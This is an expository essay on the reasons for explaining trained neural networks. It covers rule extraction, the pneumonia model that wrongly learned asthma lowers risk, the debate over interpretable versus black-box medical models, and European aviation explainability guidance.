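# Why explain a trained neural network? Safety, verification and knowledge extraction

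## The reasons given in 1995 for explaining trained networks

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an answer from a list of numbers using many small weighted sums. A training procedure adjusts the weights on a set of worked examples until the outputs come close to the right answers, so nobody writes down the steps the program should follow. The trained network then handles new cases with its weights fixed. By the mid-1990s, researchers had trained networks to steer a vehicle and to pick out genes in DNA sequences.

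A trained neural network gives an answer without a reason for it. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that such networks might not reach their full potential without some way of explaining them. They surveyed methods of rule extraction, which derive if-then rules or a decision tree that reproduces what a trained network does. They wanted such rules partly because users expect an explanation, safety-critical applications require one, and engineers can hardly verify software that contains an unexplained network. Rules might also show where a network will generalise badly, reveal unnoticed relationships in the data, and supply entries for knowledge bases.

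### What a trained network contains

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the standard description. Units sit in layers. Input units carry the features of a case, such as a patient's age, output units carry the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

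net input = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + bias

The unit then squashes this sum into a fixed range, often with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−net input)), which runs from 0 to 1. Training measures the error over all the examples, uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weights accordingly, repeating this many times.

Training sets each weight to lower the error, but that does not give the weight a meaning. Craven names several obstacles to understanding a trained network. Even the networks of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, so nobody can work it out in isolation. And a feature that means something to a specialist may be spread across many hidden units, each of which also helps represent other features.

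A single unit is small enough to read completely. Suppose it has three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, with weights 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and that it fires when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 3.0. (A threshold of 3.0 is the same thing as a bias of −3.0 and a cut-off at zero.) There are eight possible inputs:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.0 | no |
| yes | no | no | 2.0 | no |
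| no | yes | no | 1.9 | no |
| no | no | yes | 2.1 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 3.9 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 4.1 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 4.0 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 6.0 | yes |

The unit fires exactly when at least two of the three inputs A, B and C are "yes". This is an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Here it replaces three ordinary rules (A and B, A and C, B and C).

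The inputs are interchangeable, though someone looking only at the weights might conclude that C matters most and B least. Weights of 1.6, 1.6 and 2.9 with the same threshold give the same rule, even though the third weight is nearly twice as large as the others.

### The standard set by expert systems

The expectation that a program should explain itself came from expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, together with facts about the current case, and a separate part of the program applies the rules to the facts. A well-documented example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of its rules in full in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it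 is *Neisseria*.

Physicians could interrupt a MYCIN consultation to ask for an explanation. After a question about whether an infection began in hospital, for example, typing WHY displayed the rule being tested. The display listed three laboratory findings already established, marked the condition still to be established, and named the family of bacteria that they would together indicate. Typing WHY again gave the purpose of identifying that family. Typing HOW showed the basis for a finding, which might be another rule or the physician's answer to an earlier question.

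The facility grew out of a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in programming code. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, recall that the group only later realized an English version would be useful to physicians. In a subsequent survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Buchanan and Shortliffe list five purposes of explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give much the same list, including persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate. These purposes can conflict, because debugging requires an explanation that exposes mistakes, while an explanation can also win acceptance for wrong advice.

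MYCIN's rules were its program, so printing them gave a true account of what it had done, a great advantage over a neural network. Readers could still find that account puzzling. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why one simple rule, about giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, was so difficult to understand. The medical reason for caution is that the drug can stain developing teeth, which a rule linking age directly to the choice of drug leaves out. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe the general problem as missing "support knowledge", the facts that connect a rule's conditions to its conclusion.

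### Six reasons, each with three premises

In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) restated the 1995 reasons and applied them to support vector machines, another opaque learning method. Each reason is an argument with three premises: someone needs something, an explanation provides it, and no easier remedy does. Diederich usually gives the most space to the need and hardly compares explanations with easier remedies.

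Diederich considers explanation for the user the main goal of rule extraction. A person who has to act on an output needs grounds for accepting or rejecting it. Extracted rules can provide those grounds, while a published error rate, though much easier to produce, does not. Physicians clearly need such grounds, because they bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do on a program's advice. It is less certain that extracted rules meet this need, since Diederich concedes that extraction tends to produce many rules with many conditions, and that such rule sets "offer limited or no explanation capability".

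The case for explaining networks in safety-critical use rests on transparency, which Diederich defines as internal states that people can reach and interpret unambiguously. Diederich calls it mandatory if networks are to gain acceptance in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. These uses require assurance that the network won't make a dangerous decision in some untested region of inputs. An explanation should let engineers explore such regions, but the argument holds only if neither further testing nor a simple safeguard around the network, such as a hard limit on a drug dose, would give equal assurance. "Mandatory" could mean that regulators may refuse an opaque system whatever its record, or that opacity may itself make accidents more likely, and the two claims need separate evidence.

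The need also varies between projects. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain an accident afterwards, for legal reasons, with one where no accident is allowed and engineers must predict behaviour in advance. An explanation of one past decision might serve the first project well but be nearly useless to the second.

Verification means showing that a system satisfies a stated requirement. If a larger system needs verifying, so does every component, including the network. Extracted rules would help by describing the network's behaviour in a form that engineers can compare with the specification. This argument also assumes that engineers could not check the network directly, or settle for testing, with less effort. Diederich claims only that extraction "decompiles" the network, which is "about half-way to software verification". A proof about the rules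 applies to the network only if the two agree on every permitted input.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that many learned systems have no clear specification. Without one, engineers may have nothing to compare a rule set with, even if it is perfectly readable.

The argument about generalisation concerns poor training data. If the examples are few or unrepresentative, developers need to know where the network will fail. Diederich notes that this is hard to find out even with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. An experienced reader of the rules might foresee a failure or spot a region where the data need supplementing. This is the only case where Diederich says explicitly why a less laborious method is inadequate. But an external test, on examples from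 another source, could expose the same failure without an explanation of the network, if suitable examples exist.

One reason for explaining a network was data exploration, which aims to learn about the world rather than the network. A network may have learned relationships that scientists want to find and nobody has noticed, and extracting rules from its weights would reveal them. This argument holds only if the relationships are real as well as present in the network, and if ordinary statistics could not find them as easily in the same data.

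The last reason, supplying rules for expert systems, is the one most clearly tied to its time. Getting these rules by interviewing specialists was slow. A network could instead learn from examples, and extraction would turn what it had learned into rules for the knowledge base. The obvious simpler alternative is to run a rule-learning program on the examples, without a network. In 2008, Diederich singled out the expert-system reason as the one that may not apply to the newer methods.

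### What Craven and Shavlik wanted explanations for

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed extraction methods at the University of Wisconsin in the same years. They gave a shorter list of two reasons in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*: designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in it, and a system may discover features whose importance nobody had recognised. Craven's thesis adds explaining individual cases, finding better input features to raise accuracy, and refining an incomplete theory of the subject. Towell and Shavlik, and Alexander and Mozer, also mention applying what a network has learned to related problems.

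These lists overlap with the 1995 one on confidence and discovery but differ in emphasis. Craven discusses validation in "a position of trust", such as medical diagnosis, but not checking a network against a software specification. Much of the interest is in building a better model.

Craven also argues that training a network and then explaining it can be worth the extra work, because on some problems networks predict better than methods whose results people can read from the start. In Craven and Shavlik's results for a heart-disease data set of 303 patients, networks were right on 84.5% of test cases. Decision trees extracted from the networks were right on 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for trees that a standard program learned directly from the data.

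This does support the third premise, but the data set was small and both baselines were decision-tree learners. Craven and Shavlik did not test a simple weighted score, which people can also read. It might have done well, because one of the network designs they allowed had no hidden units and was therefore little more than a weighted score. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* also allows that the search for a suitable technique may end in the choice of a transparent model.

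### Rules, attributions and accounts of internal parts

Three common forms of explanation are rules, attribution and accounts of internal parts. Attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. An account of internal parts describes what particular units or groups of units compute and how they combine. Baron's survey from the period, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, reports that early researchers studied internal representations, but that their findings were specific to particular domains, and that others turned to rules in search of something more general. Researchers have since returned to studying internal parts under the name of mechanistic interpretability.

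The forms can give quite different impressions of the same computation. When all three inputs to the three-input unit are "yes", the weighted sum is 6.0. Multiplying each input by its weight gives attributions of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Another method is to switch off one input at a time and see whether the answer changes. Any two inputs are enough to keep the answer the same, so every input scores zero. Both calculations are correct, but they don't show that the unit needs two inputs out of three, which is clear from the rule.

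Methods also differ in what they need from the network, and some need its weights. Craven gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, which fires when the total is above zero. A candidate rule is "if inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the unit fires". Those settings give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the two remaining inputs can add only 0 to 4, so the total stays positive. This proves the rule without trying every case it covers. Without the condition on input 5, the total can drop to −3, and the shorter rule fails.

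Such proofs are harder in networks with hidden layers. Craven describes a method by Stephen Gallant that passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. It accepts only rules that hold, but they may be narrower than necessary because the method treats the hidden units as independent. The number of candidate rules is also a problem. With n yes/no inputs, there are 3ⁿ rules of the form "this and this and not that", since a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. For 30 inputs, that is about 200 trillion rules.

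Other methods only query the network, submitting inputs and recording outputs. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) recasts extraction as a learning problem in which the network labels as many examples as the learner requests. Craven and Shavlik's later tree-growing program, Trepan, works the same way. Querying works on any opaque model, whatever its internal design. Eight queries fully determine the behavior of the three-input unit, but thirty yes/no inputs allow over a billion combinations, and a sample of a few thousand gives statistical evidence about the rest, not proof. That weakness matters much more for verification than for suggesting a hypothesis to a scientist.

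### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

*Understanding the data*, a lecture page on rule extraction, summarises the 1995 criteria for rule quality as accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model or set of rules gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Consistency is whether repeated training runs lead to rules that classify new cases the same way.

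High fidelity does not guarantee high accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose that on a yes/no task a network is right on 90 of 100 cases and the rules agree with it on 95. On each of the other five, exactly one of them is right. The rules are therefore right on 85 cases if the network is right on all five disagreements, and on 95 if it is wrong on all five. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, fidelity was 94.1% and the networks' accuracy was 84.5%, so the trees' accuracy could have been anywhere from 78.6% to 90.4%. It was 81.8%, which means the trees were wrong more often than the networks where the two disagreed.

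A worthless explanation can also have high fidelity. If a network raises an alarm for 5 patients in 100, the rule "never raise an alarm" agrees with it on the other 95. The rule therefore has a fidelity of 95%, but it explains none of the alarms. Researchers also usually measure fidelity on cases that resemble the training data, so the figure is of little use for judging an explanation on unfamiliar inputs, which matter most for safety.

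Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Rules for finding a network's weaknesses should reproduce its mistakes, while rules for a knowledge base should be true, even where the network is wrong. Neither measure covers faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. For example, the eight-row table above matches the three-input unit's output in every case but doesn't describe the weighted sum the unit computes.

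Comprehensibility, how easily people can inspect and understand an explanation, is the hardest of these to measure. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge this and count symbols and branching points instead. Their heart-disease trees averaged 11.8 branching points, compared with 17.5 for the trees learned directly from the data, but had slightly more symbols. Such counts are easy to compute and repeatable, and a tree with hundreds of branches is surely harder to follow than one with a dozen. But they don't reflect what the reader already knows, so MYCIN's short tetracycline rule would have scored very well even for a reader who lacked the background to understand it.

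## A pneumonia model kept from patients because it could not be read

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They reported that a neural network predicted best, but they did not use it on patients because they could not tell what it had learned. Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had trained the network as a graduate student, published the story with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), as a reason to use models that people can read. The case concerns two of the 1995 reasons, safety and foreseeing where a network will go wrong.

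### The patients and the models

Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, so even a modest fall in admissions would save a lot of money. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

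The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The main alternatives were logistic regression, which turns a weighted score into a probability, and a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, explain why accuracy alone was a poor guide for the rule learner. When they counted a death among patients labelled low-risk as no worse than a needless admission, the rules were right about 90% of patients, but they labelled nearly everyone low-risk, and about 10% of those patients died. When they counted such a death as 30 times as bad, accuracy fell to 45%, but the rules labelled only 35% of patients low-risk, and 1% of these died, the rate the project's clinicians wanted.

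The network's lead was smaller than the story suggests. Among the 30% of patients that each model in the 1997 comparison rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the network and logistic regression. They calculated that detecting a difference between logistic regression and the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average.

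Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression by a wide margin on a second set of patients, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUCs reported for the two models match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients, some treated at home. Its models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or certain emergencies requiring intensive care.

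In that study the rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, and the difference from the network's 0.863 was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with a smaller training set and later dropped to 0.774, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. So the network probably predicted best, but the rule learner, which people could read, came very close.

### The asthma rule

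The rule learner found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often sending them straight to intensive care. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Caruana put the death rate of patients with asthma at almost half that of other patients.

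Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die without intensive care, but hospitals give it to all of them and only 5% die. The records then show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without, and a model trained on them will predict half the risk for patients with asthma. If doctors rely on the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma will miss the intensive care that lowered their death rate, and 200 of every 1,000 sent home will die instead of 50.

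A held-out test rewards this error, because the same hospitals treated the test patients in the same way. Suppose the test set contains 300 patients with asthma, of whom 15 die, and 2,700 without, of whom 270 die. Two models that look only at asthma both give patients without it a 10% risk of death. For patients with asthma, the first model gives a risk of 5% and the second gives 20%, their true risk if sent home. The first predicts 15 deaths among the asthma patients, the number that occurred, while the second predicts 60. The first has an AUC of 0.53 and the second 0.47, which is worse than guessing. Choosing by test score would therefore pick the dangerous model. Testing at other hospitals wouldn't help if they also rushed asthma patients into intensive care.

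The researchers already knew about this weakness in general terms. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Their data covered only hospital patients, and they noted that randomly assigning sick people to home care would be unethical. Ambrosino and colleagues had given the same warning in 1995. The source of the data was therefore enough to show that the predictions might be unsafe for some patients, and the rule identified a particular group.

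The 2005 study added patients treated at home, but its savings estimate still assumed that the hospitalized patients the network would have sent home would have done equally well there. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, including 132 whom hospitals had admitted. Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, estimated that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. They called the estimate preliminary and listed this assumption among others.

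The evidence for the asthma story is limited to Caruana's recollections, since the 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but do not mention the rule. The doctors' explanation was an informed guess, and later medical studies suggest that treatment may not be the whole cause. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is a cohort study of people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It found that, after adjustment for other differences, those with stable asthma died at a rate about 35% lower over 28 days than those without asthma. All of these patients were critically ill, so faster admission to intensive care is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

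*Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found that women with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were less likely to die in hospital if they also had asthma. It suggests several possible explanations, including selection bias and milder pneumonia on admission. If something similar was true in the 1980s, sending asthma patients home would have been less dangerous than the project's doctors feared. The rule could not show whether this was the case, because it described a pattern in the records without giving its cause.

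### Why the researchers dropped the network

Caruana assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same data. That alone was no reason to abandon it, because the researchers could have retrained it without asthma patients or admitted every patient with asthma whatever the network predicted. But Caruana worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive especially aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend sending them home.

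The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

The warning came from reading a different model, and it was reasonable to infer that the network had the same fault, but nobody explained the network itself. The researchers could easily have checked it directly by switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" for the test patients and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Doing the same for the other 45 variables would have taken little extra work and might well have exposed more suspicious patterns, though it could have missed any that appear only when several conditions occur together.

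### A model that doctors can read and edit

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a more accurate kind of readable model. It was an improved version of the generalised additive model, which statisticians developed in the 1980s. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Training fits each f to the data as a curve that can bend or jump, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. The function that squashes a network unit's sum into the range from 0 to 1 also turns this score into a probability. A patient whose contributions cancel out has a score of about −2.2, which means a 10% risk of death. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and a one-point increase would raise this patient's risk to 23%.

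Caruana and colleagues also let the model include contributions from pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which people can view as a heat map. Their pneumonia model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs. They split the 14,199 patients into training and test sets the same way the 1997 study did. The table compares the model's score with those of other models. Its two columns cover different patients and outcomes, so only scores within a column are comparable.

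| Model | AUC for dire outcomes (2005) | AUC for death (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 | not reported |
| Neural network | 0.863 | not reported |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | not reported | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | not reported | 0.849 |
| Additive model | not reported | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | not reported | 0.858 |

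The 2015 table doesn't include the old network, but Caruana and colleagues say it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients. That would put it at about 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

A doctor reads the additive model as a series of graphs in which higher means more risk. The asthma graph has only two values, and the one for "yes" is lower, meaning that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The doctor can delete the asthma term by setting its contribution to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the model's predictions overall. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training, probably because related inputs, such as wheezing, could then pick up part of the same pattern, where it would be harder to spot.

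Knowing how far to redraw the graph is harder. In the invented example, deleting the term would raise the predicted risk for an asthma patient from 5% to about 10%, still half the true risk at home. The records can't supply the right figure because they contain no untreated asthma patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, calls its change to the asthma term conservative, since asthma patients arguably ought to have a higher risk than others.

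The graphs also showed more of the patterns Caruana had feared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's later accounts add heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner had not revealed these patterns. Other graphs showed quirks in the records. For example, no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored every normal or missing value as zero.

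Catching such an error depends on a reader finding the graph odd. If intensive care had cut asthma deaths from 20% to 10%, the rate for everyone else, the asthma graph would have been flat and nobody would have questioned it. Sending those patients home would still have doubled their risk of death.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting next year's costs would want to keep it, because patients with asthma do survive more often under existing care. The term becomes dangerous when someone uses the prediction to change that care.

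### Does high-stakes use require an explanation?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, users can't be sure whether the case they are looking at is in the other 10%.

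Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. When Rudin worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and fixing the data. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but three simple rules about age and past crimes predict just as well.

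The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, since the inputs were familiar clinical measurements and a readable model roughly matched the network on both sets of patients. They give less support to Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations. To show that a network contains no dangerous patterns, an explanation would have to cover everything the network does, but a partial explanation can be enough to reveal a single danger. Rough rules extracted from the network would have been very useful if they had included the one about asthma. A readable model also does not protect anyone by itself. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned the asthma pattern, and people still had to notice it and object.

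In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) disputes the claim that doctors should trust a program only if someone can justify its advice from medical knowledge. London argues that medicine already relies on treatments whose workings are unknown, provided that good evidence shows they work. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

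The pneumonia network would not have met London's standard, however, because it had only predicted the outcomes of past cases. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. Equivalent evidence for the network would require a trial of decisions made with its help. Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997, in which a randomly chosen half of the doctors would have access to the program. Such trials are feasible. The 2005 paper cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

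But a trial would be a bad way to discover the asthma problem. Suppose 10% of those 1,743 patients had asthma, half of those with asthma had doctors with access to the network, and those doctors followed its advice to send them home. At the invented death rates, about 17 of these 87 patients would die instead of 4. More probably, the doctors would ignore the advice for these patients. The trial would then find no harm, and the fault would remain for later users who trusted the network more. Reading the rule at a project meeting revealed the problem without either risk.

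Some writers have used safety as an argument against interpretability, suggesting that a preference for interpretable medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. In the pneumonia case, the strength of the charge depends on how much accuracy was lost. Choosing logistic regression over the network lowered AUC by about 0.02 on the larger set of patients and 0.09 on the smaller one. Choosing the rules would have lowered it by about 0.01 on the smaller set.

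Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), treats explanation as one of several means to ends such as safety. In the asthma case, other means were available. The hospital could have admitted all asthma patients regardless of the prediction, and switching the asthma input on and off would have confirmed the fault. But a standing order of this kind works only after someone has thought of asthma, and the rule learner revealed a problem that nobody was looking for. It did this by making a pattern in the data readable, without explaining the network. The case is therefore strong evidence for training a readable model alongside an opaque one, but much weaker evidence that the network itself has to be explained.

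### Explanations shown to doctors with each prediction

The Pittsburgh doctors questioned the asthma rule before any patient's care depended on it. Many developers now hope instead that a doctor who sees an explanation next to each prediction will accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

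Without help, clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. When Jabbour and colleagues showed them predictions from deliberately biased models, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice, which is what matters most for safety.

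The form of the explanation may be part of the reason. "Asthma lowers the risk" states the mistake outright, so a doctor can disagree with it. A heat map shows which parts of the input a model relied on, but not how the model used them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute".

In their 2025 review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen find a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. The pneumonia program would have been acceptable by that standard, since it was intended for physicians who were unsure whether to treat a patient at home and who would still make the decision. But the clinicians in Jabbour's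 experiment also made the final decisions, and biased predictions still led them to make mistakes.

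## Explanation as a condition of approval: aviation guidance and European law

Diederich's claim that transparency is mandatory for neural networks in air traffic control was a researcher's judgement about what users would accept. When a regulator makes explanation mandatory, it can refuse to approve a product without one. European regulators have spent several years drafting such requirements for aviation, and European law also entitles some people to an explanation of decisions about them. The requirements differ a good deal in what must be explained, and most of the aviation ones are not yet binding.

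### Safety cases and the advisory role

Engineers often justify a dangerous machine with a safety case, a written argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a British defence standard that requires "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence". Engineers divide a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence such as a test or a proof. For an insulin pump, one claim might be that the software calculates doses correctly, and another that the valve cannot pass more than a safe amount in an hour. The valve's limit would protect patients from an overdose even if the software were wrong.

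Kurd and Kelly reported that nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for a neural network. Industry therefore kept networks in advisory roles, where a person or another system makes the final decision. They proposed four claims that a safety case for a network should establish:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it that engineers can show to be safe.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so further learning does not spoil what it already gets right.
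- It tolerates inputs outside the specified range.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Only the claim about the intended function clearly calls for an explanation. Kurd and Kelly, citing the 1995 survey, suggest supporting it with rule extraction that analyses individual units and weights. They consider querying the network from outside insufficient. A monitor that checks each output against fixed limits could support the claim about hazardous outputs. Freezing the weights after training would remove most of the worry about further learning, but the network could then no longer adapt.

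The international standard IEC 61508-7 already described an external monitor of this kind, called a "safety bag". The monitor keeps a system from entering an unsafe state even if the designers made mistakes in the specification or the program. For example, a safety bag around a network that controls a furnace would cut the fuel above a certain temperature, whatever the network's output. The standard allowed networks in safety-critical systems only at the lowest level of safety integrity.

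Neither an advisory role nor a safety bag requires anyone to explain the network. However, a safety bag works only if engineers can state a limit in advance, which is easy for a furnace but hard for the choice of an airport in an emergency. An advisory role depends on a person noticing bad advice, but biased predictions misled many of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

### The aviation rules in 2026

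Conventional aviation software gains approval largely through traceability. Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a requirement, so that the program contains nothing without a stated purpose. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a network because its weights come from training and appear in no requirement. Engineers therefore have no way to say which requirement a given weight serves. An ordinary network with fixed weights is as repeatable as any other program, so the paper is wrong to argue that networks also break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output.

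The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far issued mainly guidance. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. The paper lists objectives that an applicant "should" meet, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person present only remotely or not at all.

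Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. So no general rule in force at that point required a network in an aircraft to be explainable.

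The guidance can nevertheless become a condition of approval for an individual applicant. In its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA reports that it already applies the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for designs that the existing rules don't adequately cover.

### Who needs an explanation, and at what level of automation

EASA distinguishes four groups of people who need explanations: developers, certifiers, operational users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and those who analyse the system's behaviour afterwards, such as accident investigators. Developers, certifiers and investigators want details of how the network works internally so that they can find bias, locate the inputs on which it performs badly, or reconstruct what went wrong. Pilots and controllers want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it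 has just done.

For the technical groups, EASA expects to need explanations at every level of automation, with the demands depending mainly on how critical the system is. For the user, they depend on how much authority the system has:

| Level | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: supports perception | Better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
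| 1B: supports decisions | Suggested diversion airport | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A: performs set tasks under supervision | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough to cooperate with the system |
| 2B: shares and reassigns tasks | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate a common plan |
| 3A: acts alone, but a person can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
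| 3B: acts without supervision | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

The system with the most authority therefore does not have to provide its users with an explanation. This is consistent, because explanations for users are meant to support their decisions, and at level 3B users make none. But safety assurance then depends entirely on evidence that developers and certifiers gather beforehand and on monitoring during flight.

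EASA also recognises that explanations take up a pilot's attention. A long explanation can slow the pilot down, and EASA sees no benefit in giving one in real time when the situation is time-critical. Pilots can then rely on what they learned in training about how the system behaves, which EASA calls "latent explainability". This takes less work than generating an explanation for every output, and in an emergency it may be the only option.

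### What would satisfy one requirement

EASA's concept paper has 19 numbered objectives on explainability. Objective 12 is that explanations should be relevant, meaning that the recipient can use them to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off it made and the sources of its data. Developers are already working on products that would have to meet this objective. AVweb describes a cockpit assistant by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, and the company says it intends crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning.

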